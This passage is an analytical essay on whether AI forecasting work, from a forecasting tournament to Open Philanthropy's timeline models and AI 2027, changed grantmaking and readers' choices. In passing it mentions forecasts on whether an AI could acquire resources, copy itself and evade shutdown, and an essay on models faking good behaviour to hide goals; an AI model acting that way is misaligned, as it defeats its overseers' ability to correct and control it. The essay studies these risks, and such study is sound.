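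The experts and superforecasters didn't converge. The institute's July 2023 summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

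Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing outcome is due soon. As this explanation led them to predict, the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not particularly extreme short-run ones.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his teammates were anonymous. Another participant doubted that written comment threads could handle disagreements this complicated and had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%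 of the superforecasters.

This is discouraging evidence about whether a model's output changes beliefs. The contestants spent months with other people's numbers and reasons and had a financial incentive to engage with them, while a funder spends much less time on a report. But the result may not apply to grantmakers, because someone looking for a way to spend money well has less to defend than a contestant with a public position.

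### How the call for proposals used the tournament

Open Philanthropy published the call in November 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who had written the biological anchors report, drafted most of it. Open Philanthropy mainly argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle whether AI agents (language models connected to tools so they can carry out tasks) would soon transform the economy or cause catastrophes. Most benchmarks at the time tested whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would take a human professional hours, such as refactoring a large codebase.

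The tournament appears in a footnote to the remark that debate about AI "doesn't tend to lead to much agreement". Open Philanthropy split the participants into thirds by how worried they were. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% in the most worried third and 0.01% in the least worried. Yet both groups expected the best AI in 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects.

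A test can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Both sides predicted 87% on MATH, so an actual score of 87% would not help an undecided observer judge which side is right.

Another footnote describes a question on which the two sides did disagree, from the institute's then-unpublished follow-up project. It asked whether a group such as ARC Evals, the team that became METR, would conclude by 2030 that an AI could acquire resources, copy itself and evade shutdown. The concerned group's median was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. If an observer starts out thinking each group is equally likely to have the better view, a "yes" would raise the concerned group's probability from 50% to 97%, while a "no" would lower it only to 42%. Open Philanthropy called this preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks can change minds.

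The call supports only part of the institute's account. Open Philanthropy cited the tournament to show that the two sides agreed about benchmarks, not to support the prediction that AI would soon reach top scores on them. The call mentions that scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, but it doesn't refer to the tournament there. AI systems passed both 2030 forecasts years early, which doesn't weaken the funder's argument because it depended on the two sides agreeing, not on their being right.

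By the time the call closed in July 2024, Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million in grants of widely varying size. Matthew Kenney, a researcher, received $397,350 to measure how well AI agents can speed up AI research. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a companion call for other kinds of evidence led to another $2–3 million. In the companion call, Coefficient Giving listed the tournament as an example of the work it wanted to fund, though the benchmarks call had explicitly ruled such work out.

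### Running the five tests

The call passes the timing test. The tournament ended in October 2022 and the institute published its report in July 2023. In late July and early August, Cotra drafted a four-page description of the projects she wanted, and the call followed in November. But the date that matters is when Cotra first saw the numbers, which may have been before July, since Open Philanthropy was citing the follow-up project before it was published.

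Outsiders can't properly run the prior-plan test because no plan from before the tournament is public. Cotra's account to 80,000 Hours helps a little. She said that from 2015 to 2022, most decisions in Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme depended on whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. A narrow call with detailed requirements was a clear change from that. But she had already discussed METR's tests of AI agents on the same podcast in May 2023, two months before the institute's report came out. If she hadn't yet seen the tournament's results, she had the central idea without them.

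The testimony is weak evidence that the tournament changed the choice. The decision-maker cited the tournament publicly at the time, which doesn't happen with most forecasts, but the footnotes cite it to support a premise, not as the reason for the call. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament research, commented on a draft, so a citation was likely even if the tournament made no difference. If the chance of a citation was 90% if the tournament made the difference and 60% if it didn't, the footnotes would raise the outsider's estimate that it did from 30% to only 39%.

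The institute is the source of the claim that the tournament helped inspire the call. Its chief executive, who has disclosed his interest in the matter, reports hearing that the tournament played a role in the launch. The institute also runs LEAP, an expert panel that came out of the companion call.

Other statements from the time give different reasons. Before launching, Cotra emailed 47 senior people in AI safety to ask whether the project would do more harm than good. She compared the work she wanted to that of ARC Evals, and said it could convince people that powerful AI is near, if that is true, and make it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, start from the disagreement over whether language models will automate most remote jobs or are a parlour trick, and add that regulators and companies rely on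 capability tests. The tournament is good evidence of that disagreement, but Cotra would probably have known about it anyway.

The public documents aren't enough to run the reversal test, though they suggest what would have happened. The opposite output, sharp disagreement about MATH and MMLU, would have made existing benchmarks more useful for settling the argument and weakened one reason for the call. But the complaint that multiple-choice questions don't measure whether an agent can do a professional's job would have been just as strong, so Cotra would probably have launched the call anyway.

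The call fails the rivals test, because any two of four other influences would plausibly have been enough to prompt it. It opens with the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. METR had already built a set of agent tasks that Cotra could point to, and she could easily have known about them, since she discloses in the call that she is married to the founder of METR's parent organisation. She told 80,000 Hours that many academics were keen to move into testing agents. She was also taking over a grant portfolio whose previous staff had all left, and she strongly wanted to fund research for reasons she could defend in detail.

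The tournament is more likely to have changed what the call asked for than to have caused the call. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make sceptics more worried and a low score would reassure the people who were worried. This is an unusual requirement for a benchmark, and it is close to the lesson of the MATH and MMLU forecasts. Comparing Cotra's drafts from before and after she saw the tournament's results, and before and after Karger's comments, could show whether the requirement came from the tournament. If it did, the tournament influenced how Open Philanthropy spent $25 million, but it can't be credited with the full amount.

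### Whether the result was better

Even proof that a model changed a choice would not show that the choice was better. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she was pretty happy with the outcome and mentioned Cybench, a test of hacking ability that many standard evaluations now use. She also said a sceptic could argue that, with less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. That alternative is a starting point for comparison, but nobody has estimated what those other grants would have achieved.

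The result could even be negative. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were larger. Of the 30 people who answered Cotra's survey, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The survey is useful because it shows what informed people expected before Open Philanthropy gave out the money, although Cotra chose the respondents and all of them worked on reducing AI risk.

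The call's stated aim was to bring people who start from very different views closer together, so its success could be measured by comparing forecasts from sceptics and worriers before and after AI scores rose on the new benchmarks. LEAP repeatedly asks its panellists about benchmark scores and real-world effects, and could supply some of these forecasts. Cotra herself now doubts that benchmarks alone can bring the two groups together. She told 80,000 Hours that AI systems keep reaching top scores on each new set of benchmarks without anyone feeling sure that the result means danger, and that she would rather watch how much faster AI companies are making discoveries.

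## Did Open Philanthropy's timeline models change what it funded?

Open Philanthropy's timeline models probably did not change its funding much, at least for technical safety research. An effect should be easiest to find at Open Philanthropy, because it employed both the people who built the early timeline models and the people who chose the grants. But it made AI risk a high priority four years before Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report, and the insiders who have discussed this publicly mostly remember planning for transformative AI to arrive early, whatever the median forecast was.

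Much of what outsiders know comes from an argument in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on two forums, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) asked insiders to correct his belief that long timelines and low risk estimates had determined how Open Philanthropy spent its money. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had sought funding from Open Philanthropy. The man who ran the funder's AI work at the time wrote a long reply.

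### A priority without a model

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, estimated in an essay that the probability of transformative AI within twenty years was above 10%. He wrote that AI risk would "probably still be a focus area" without this belief, but that the belief was important to giving the cause as high a priority as he planned. One participant in the 2025 argument quoted this passage.

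That is close to a decision threshold, and few funders have published anything as clear. Karnofsky named a number and said, roughly, that below it the cause would stay on the list but rank lower.

The 10% did not come from a published model. Karnofsky relied heavily on conversations with three technical advisers who were also friends (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt). He warned readers that they were junior researchers and not a representative sample.

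Other people in the same circle also arrived at early dates without much calculation. In 2017 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, ran an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in which he and seven colleagues each drew a curve of when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Nobody saw anyone else's curve. The eight medians, which Ord reported in reply to Yudkowsky, ran from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

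A small, cheap panel therefore gave a date almost two decades earlier than the one the elaborate model produced three years later. Karnofsky now puts more than 50% on arrival by about 2031, which is closer to the panel's date. This doesn't settle which forecast was better. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that Cotra was forecasting a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, a very demanding standard, and he still finds a median of around 2050 reasonable for that.

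Published forecasts may also differ from the ones people used. One participant described a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but would not say so openly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into rather than dangerous. If that memory is accurate, a researcher who compared grants only with published forecasts would be using the wrong forecasts.

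### What the 2020 report could have changed

Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it is about 20% by 2036. Karnofsky's threshold for that year was 10%, and he already thought the probability was above it, so the report put the funder further above a threshold it had already passed.

Karnofsky's own statements barely changed. In November 2021, after the report, he wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and that he could sympathise with someone who said 40–50%. He put the chance at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He told Yudkowsky that this was the best public account of his views that month and "broadly for several years before that too". His public estimate for 2036, the date that mattered most to the cause's priority, was therefore "at least 10%" both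 before and after Open Philanthropy's most influential model.

Open Philanthropy had other timeline models besides the report. Davidson published one in 2021 that gave significantly later dates, and his compute-centric model, published in January 2023, gave significantly earlier ones. An engineer who worked on the compute-centric model recalled that Davidson had its basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so staff could by then have consulted three calculations that pointed to quite different decades. If grants had followed the models, someone ought to be able to say which one, but nobody in the 2025 argument did.

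The spreadsheet changed at least one person's mind, though he was not choosing Open Philanthropy's grants. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's version at the time, replaced the inputs he disagreed with, and ended with a median of around 2030. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions and not the other way round, though he found the cause hard to pin down. Both may be right, since a model can help users think by showing which input drives the date and still constrain the answer very little.

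### What the insiders remember

Yudkowsky accepted that some Open Philanthropy staff held other views, but his claim was about who held power there. He wanted evidence that anyone who expected AGI in less than 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He recalled staff telling him in person that the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith were representative, and that MIRI should address its requests to those premises. He was unimpressed by concessions such as "10% by 2036", which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it goes down within the week, while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats.

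One person who replied largely accepted his description of the beliefs, agreeing that around 2020 Open Philanthropy's view was something like a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. He had seen some of this from inside the field, because he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley laboratory, while Open Philanthropy funded it. He is almost certainly Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate there and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. But he thought the beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always want to act on the early and dangerous scenarios, which are easier to influence.

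He pointed to a similar argument by a participant called Buck, presumably Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy has funded. Buck thought most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to scenarios in which AI arrives sooner and is riskier than Yudkowsky described. Buck wrote that the grants would have been very different if the funder had simply done whatever was best for arrival after 30 years and risk below 10%.

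The two men's phrases "little difference" and "strongly affected" describe the same thing. The early part of the distribution shaped the grants, but the median, which is the number people usually quote from Cotra's report, did not.

Karnofsky agreed with them, and his view matters most because he oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason for urgent action. He had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He also objected to judging decisions by predictions at all. He compared himself to a trader, who must decide what to buy and what to hedge, and who puts much less work into estimating a full probability distribution for the price.

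All of this is testimony from memory, several years old, from people with something at stake. Karnofsky is defending his own record, Buck and Shah worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, got less than he thought it deserved. Neither Buck nor Karnofsky named a grant that the early scenarios had produced. Yudkowsky named no grant that Cotra's median had prevented. He implied that it had affected MIRI's funding, but another reason is on record. According to another participant, Open Philanthropy's write-up of a MIRI grant gave a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million and explained that it chose the bottom because of the signal this would send.

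The funder's grants are also some evidence. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that in the early years it mainly funded training pipelines and young research centres. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. A grant like that takes perhaps five years to produce results, so it makes sense if AGI is 10 to 20 years away but is nearly useless if AGI is three years away. Buck's claim therefore holds up better for "less than 30 years" than for the shortest scenarios on Karnofsky's list.

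Yudkowsky also suspected that a model could shape grants without the funder consulting it, because applicants learn what the funder believes and write to suit. Shah recalled staff trying to prevent this. One declined to give him an opinion so that grantees would not adapt to the funder's beliefs, which he found frustrating. He also thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy anyway. Comparing applications from before and after 2020 would test Yudkowsky's suspicion better than anyone's memory, but only Coefficient Giving could do it.

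### The five tests

The 2020 report came too late to influence Open Philanthropy's most important decision, which was to make AI risk a priority. It could have influenced any individual grant made from late 2020 onwards, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

The evidence also doesn't show that the model changed Open Philanthropy's earlier plan. The 2016 essay set out a plan before the model existed, and Karnofsky's account of his later years describes the same plan. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that Open Philanthropy was already assuming that transformative AI could plausibly arrive early before she wrote the report.

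The decision-maker's stated reasons for the funding do not include the report. The only testimony suggesting that the report influenced funding is Yudkowsky's recollection of remarks by staff. It is second-hand, and the remarks were about how to approach the funder, not why it made its decisions.

Whether a different forecast would have changed the funding depends on the direction of the difference. If Cotra's median had been 2030, the technical grants might have looked much the same, because Karnofsky was already asking what to do with three years left. If the report had instead put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 2%, the cause should have dropped in priority, according to Karnofsky's own 2016 statement. So a late forecast could have changed Open Philanthropy's course, but an early one could hardly have done so, which is the opposite of what people usually hope or fear from such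 models.

Several other factors could also explain what Open Philanthropy funded. Its advisers' opinions were enough to set the priority in 2016. The supply of competent applicants limited the grants it could make, and Shah could not recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to take money for changing public opinion about AI. A staff member who posts as lukeprog writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy has no single institutional view on the risk itself, which makes it harder to argue that such a view determined the grants.

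Karnofsky also claims that the alternative would have led to worse results. He recalls that people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and that some wanted the funder to give out as much money as it could. He doesn't wish he had done so, even assuming AGI is a year away. In a discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one commenter argues similarly that extra money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a safe superintelligence by itself. Yudkowsky, however, thinks that Open Philanthropy's influence after ChatGPT was strongly negative. Nobody has tried to quantify any of these alternatives.

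### If early arrival is easier to influence, what is left for a model to change?

The argument that Shah and Buck make has an awkward consequence for modellers. Suppose a funder divides its budget between work that helps only if AI arrives early and work that helps only if it arrives late. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival, and suppose a dollar does *k* times as much good in the early case as in the late one. If the second million dollars does as much good as the first, the funder should put everything into early-arrival work whenever *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever

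*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

The threshold is 50% when *k* is 1 and 10% when *k* is 9, which matches Karnofsky's figure, although he never derived it this way. A funder with a 10% threshold would make the same grants whether its probability estimate was 20% or 45%, so a model that can only move the estimate between those numbers has no value for its grant decisions.

Real grants have diminishing returns, and this gives the model something to do. If each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same amount of good, the best share for early-arrival work is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*):

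| Chance of early arrival | Equal leverage (*k* = 1) | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 73% | 86% |

A funder that believes in ninefold leverage and learns that the right probability is 20% rather than 10% should move its split from 50% to 69%. Under the same assumptions, staying at 50% would be as bad as losing 7% of its budget. The organisation gave $46 million to technical safety in 2024, and 7% of that is a little over $3 million a year, enough to pay several people to build timeline models.

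But the table also shows that the funder needs to know both *k* and the probability of early arrival, because the split depends on the odds of early arrival multiplied by *k*. Mistaking fourfold leverage for ninefold changes the split as much as mistaking a 20% chance of early arrival for 36%. Timeline models estimate *p*, but nobody in the December argument estimated *k*, although the defence of Open Philanthropy's grants depends entirely on it being large.

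There are decent reasons to think *k* is large. If AI arrives late, other funders will have had decades to notice the problem, researchers will know which methods work, and a dollar given today will be a small part of total funding. If it arrives early, the field will be small and each grant will be a large part of it. But many grants need time to have an effect. A programme for school pupils has almost no leverage in a five-year scenario, and a negotiated treaty may have none. Yudkowsky thinks *k* was negative for much of what Open Philanthropy funded, since a grantmaker who mostly expects late arrival and hedges "just in case" will commission papers that do net harm. So *k* varies by grant, and a funder can't settle it once for a whole portfolio.

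A timeline model can also help funders weigh one early arrival date for transformative AI against another. Training a new researcher is feasible in ten years but usually not in three. Karnofsky asked what to do in each case, but funders also have to decide how much money to put toward each. Cotra's report was weakest on this question because its near-term probabilities depended heavily on how she weighted the anchors.

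### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky cites the result as proof of bias, saying in the LessWrong discussion that the funder "predictably" gave all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, while events were moving the other way.

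Six essays won prizes. The two first prizes were worth $50,000 each:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from financial markets. If investors expected transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it made everyone rich or killed them, people would have less reason to save and long-term real interest rates would be much higher than they are.
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

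The second prizes, $37,500 each, went to David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff. Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that developers would unintentionally create a model that fakes good behaviour to protect hidden goals. Freitas-Groff used historical reference classes to derive low starting probabilities for an AI takeover. The third prizes, $25,000 each, went to Michael Cohen, who argued that an AI trained purely to imitate humans is probably safe, and to a writer known as Froolow, who reworked Carlsmith's chain of probabilities with a Monte Carlo simulation.

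Yudkowsky is right that no prize went to an essay arguing for more alarm. But only one of the six winning essays, which received $50,000 of the $225,000 in prizes, was mainly about timelines, and timelines are the only subject on which events have so far counted against the winners. Nobody yet knows whether the low risk estimates were wrong. Cohen's essay fits the description badly, because someone can think that training AI by imitation is safe and that other training methods are very dangerous.

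Froolow's entry replaced each single probability in the chain with a range and reported a headline risk below 2%, which looks more reassuring than it is. A chain of two steps, each equally likely to be 10% or 70%, shows why. The four possible products are 1%, 7%, 7% and 49%. Their middle value is 7%, but their average is 16%, the same as a single run with 40% for each step. Someone deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost needs the average, so the low headline figure should not reassure them. The simulation does show that most of the risk comes from a minority of cases, which is a reason to find out which case is the real one.

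It is harder to judge whether the outcome was "predictable", because the direction of six winning essays shows bias only if better essays on the other side lost. One of Yudkowsky's critics said the funder ran the contest because FTX had collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charity had started a similar contest. The critic's impression was that staff were not excited by the entries. When the judges announced the winners, they did not endorse all of the arguments.

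Neither side named a grant that changed because of the contest. Its purpose was to "change our minds", but the organisation missed a simple way to test whether it did. The judges could have written down their probabilities and the next year's budget before reading the essays, and again afterwards.

The same discussion contains one comparison that favours the model. In 2020 Cotra's report projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, according to the critic, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. Anyone planning around the size of AI projects would have done much better with Cotra's model than with the superforecasters' estimates. The critic also mentions that some of the funder's advisers made unusually large investment returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. He gives no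 figures, and the returns wouldn't show that a model was responsible. But investments have measurable results, and Open Philanthropy's grants have produced nothing as easy to score.

### Why technical safety giving fell and then tripled

If shorter timelines led to more money for technical safety, giving should have risen after Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022 and Davidson's faster model followed in January 2023. Instead it fell from a peak in 2022 to $28 million in 2024, counted up to late October from the grant database by 22tom (2024) in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. About 68% of the 2024 money went to evaluations and benchmarks, the subject of a call for proposals that Cotra launched in late 2023. Without evaluations, the total was down by about 80%, which implies roughly $9 million in 2024 compared with about $45 million in 2022. The 2024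 figure lacks the last two months.

Giving fell this much while the staff's forecasts were shortening, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasts driving spending, though giving might have fallen even further if staff had forecast later dates. The simpler explanation is staffing, since Cotra took over a technical portfolio whose previous staff had all left.

Berger reports that funding for technical safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Total giving by the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, rose by more than 50% in the same year. If technical safety funding had also grown by 50%, it would have reached about $69 million, so the remaining $88 million needs another explanation.

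Berger writes that in early 2025 the team saw that more capable AI systems were making safety experiments more tractable. The field no longer lacked useful lines of research, but it was short of money and people. In response, the team published a detailed request for proposals on the research it wanted and changed its approval process so that it could move faster. Berger's explanation for these changes doesn't rest on a timeline.

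Forecasts could still have affected giving indirectly. But better AI systems make safety experiments easier and also bring forecasts forward, so giving would rise as timelines shortened even if no grantmaker looked at a forecast. Separating the two explanations would require a year in which systems improved but timelines lengthened. Something like that happened in mid-2025, which Berger describes as a possible lull, but he doesn't break the giving down by month.

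Timelines did change Berger's own mind. He had spent most of his career on global health and started out sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half-expected progress to slow, but it didn't. By March 2026 he was struck that people with short timelines had been so much more accurate than he had. He cites Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizons, AI systems doing large pieces of engineering work, and benchmark scores that rose faster than most superforecasters or domain experts had predicted. He doesn't cite the biological anchors report, Davidson's model or any other simulation.

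Extending METR's trend line is a simple quantitative model by the definition used earlier, so Berger's change of mind is some evidence that simple models influence beliefs. It is weaker evidence that they influence funding, because he says he noticed the forecasters' accuracy over the past year "and especially the last couple of months", which places much of the change after the 2025 grants had gone out. The timing is therefore poor evidence that models caused the tripling, and the testimony points to another cause.

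He also reports changes that do follow from timelines. The leadership has paid more attention to early arrival in recent months, and Claire Zabel, a senior staff member, is building a team for projects that would be useful if arrival is close. Otherwise the organisation spreads its AI funding over work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". Under this strategy, that of Project C, a funder has little need for a better estimate of the arrival date.

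Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025, when technical safety giving tripled. Berger says the organisation benefited hugely from their work, but he also sees a growing need for researchers who can turn big-picture thinking into grantmaking strategy. He calls the gap between a high-quality theoretical paper and a funding plan "large". Rebuilding an AI research team to inform grants is a potential priority for 2026. He probably would not have written this if grantmakers had been using the models to direct grants all along. His example is a paper about using AI labour for safety work, not a timeline model, but a probability distribution over arrival dates would be at least as hard to turn into a list of grantees.

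### How fast to spend

The median timeline matters a great deal when deciding how much of an endowment to spend each year, and the argument about easy influence is no reason to ignore it here. In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model for this decision. A user enters a timeline, an expected return on investments and an estimate of how quickly extra spending stops helping, and the program calculates the best spending schedule. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%.

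A stripped-down version shows why the timeline has such power here. Assume a constant yearly chance *h* that powerful AI arrives, that money left over at that point is worthless, and that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good. The best policy is then to spend a fraction *h* of the remaining capital every year, whatever the investments earn. A constant chance with a median of *M* years gives *h* = 0.69 / *M*:

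| Median arrival | Share of remaining capital to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% |
| 20 years | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 6.9% |
| 5 years | 13.9% |
| 2 years | 34.7% |

The table has no threshold, so every change in the median changes the answer, and large mistakes are expensive. If a funder spends at rate *s* when the right rate is *h*, the mistake is equivalent to losing a share 1 − (*s*/*h*)*e*^(1 − *s*/*h*) of its endowment. Planning for 30 years when the median is 10 costs 35%. Planning for 10 when it is 30 costs 59%, because the money runs low with many years left. By comparison, the budget-splitting error I described above cost 7%.

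These figures overstate what a model is worth in practice. A funder can spend at the 10-year rate for a couple of years, look at what AI systems can do, and change course. Its wealth may also grow as AI advances, and Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, which would make a dollar spent now more useful relative to one saved. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the funder can find enough good projects. Karnofsky in effect denied this when he complained about people who wanted to push dollars out of the door.

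Berger explains the pace of AI giving without any schedule of this kind. He writes that it may not increase dramatically in 2026 because grantmakers have limited time, which they must split between giving existing grantees more and creating new organisations that could absorb far more in 2027 and 2028. If the two conflict, he prefers the longer-term growth. That preference makes sense for someone whose median is in the mid-2030s, but someone who believed the AI Futures team's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would expect much of that growth to come too late. Berger gives no probability for either timeline, so outsiders can't tell whether a timeline model would have reversed his choice.

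## What did AI 2027 lead people to do?

AI 2027 reached a very large audience, but the public record of what its readers did afterward is short. It contains two career changes reported second-hand, some donations, a $100 bet, and a few stories about savings and children. Open Philanthropy published its grants, but no similar database covers the choices of AI 2027's readers, so outsiders learn about a choice only when someone mentions it.

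### Who read it

A few weeks after launching AI 2027 in April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 people who had watched one long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and appeared on shows including the New York Times's *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's. By June, a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views, according to titotal, the physicist who reviewed the simulation's code.

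Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours by describing AI 2027 as "read by millions", including US Vice President JD Vance. Millions of people may well have heard of it, but visiting the website doesn't mean reading the story, and someone who watched a video about it has probably never looked at the simulation.

Vance is the most senior known reader of AI 2027, and there is good evidence that he read it. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. His interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, followed six days later. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't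 know, because China might not pause too.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, SE Gyges thought it showed that the scenario had completely failed to make officials take a pause seriously. He thought most readers take the story as a warning about losing to China, whatever the authors intended. Another commenter replied that a vice president even considering a pause was an immensely positive result, because Washington had treated every new technology as a race with China for over a decade. The interview gives little support to either conclusion. Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause, and nobody recorded what Vance thought before he read the paper. Vance hesitated because of how China might respond, and that reason would apply equally if he expected powerful AI in 2035.

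### The choices people report

In spring 2025 Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's operations chief, posted a funding appeal titled *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team* on Manifund, a site where individuals can back projects. By then the team had run about 35 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company. According to the appeal, two people told the team that the exercise had caused them to shift their career path. These are the only career changes the team itself has claimed.

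The two reported career changes are under 1% of the 280 to 490 players that thirty-five games have room for. The real number may be higher, since most people don't write to the organisers when they change jobs. But a career change after the game doesn't show that the timeline model had an effect. Someone who spends an afternoon playing a president with no good options might change careers without caring much whether the crisis comes in 2027 or 2032.

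These are the choices that people have reported:

| Choice | Who reports it | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| Two people shifted their career path after a tabletop exercise | Vollmer | Second-hand, without names |
| Ten donations to the authors, $35,600 in all | The donors | First-hand, some with reasons |
| A $100 bet on the date of a superhuman coder | AI Futures Project | First-hand, with a named opponent and judge |
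| Unspecified "life decisions" | titotal | He saw them happen but describes none |
| Saving less, or postponing children | A blogger who defends such choices | Found in a quick search |
| Career decisions by people in AI governance | The same blogger | Acquaintances, who had other reasons for expecting early arrival |

Donations are the best-documented response to AI 2027. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave $5,000, wrote that the scenario was substantially faster than he predicted but "scarily plausible", and that it had made him more aware of questions such as whether an AI would try to align its successor. He called the gift a bet on the team's judgement. Austin Chen, who also gave $5,000, wrote that AI 2027 had shaped how he thinks about the next few years. Chris Prichard gave $15,000, the most of any donor who commented, and liked having something concrete to show friends and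 colleagues.

None of the donors gave the arrival date as a reason, and Nanda disagreed with it. They would probably have given the same money if the simulation had produced 2032 instead, so these gifts fail the reversal test. AI 2027 does seem to have led to some donations, but because of its story and the team's reputation rather than its model.

Diego Basch bet the AI 2027 team $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028. The bet makes sense for the team only if it thinks the milestone has more than a 50% chance of arriving by then. By June, Lifland had revised the model, and its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030. On those estimates, the bet had become slightly unfavorable for the team.

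Career advice based on AI timelines is easier to find than examples of people changing careers. In the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. He advised hardware engineers to build devices that would let countries check each other's data centres, and policy people to work on limits on research computing, chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. The advice goes with *AI 2040: Plan A*, the team's follow-up scenario, in which the US and China agree to hold off superintelligence until 2040. The team gives something like that deal a 5–20% chance. A listener who retrains to build verification hardware is therefore relying on that estimate at least as much as on the 2028 date.

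### What titotal found in the model

titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so in June 2025 he published a long critique of the timeline model.

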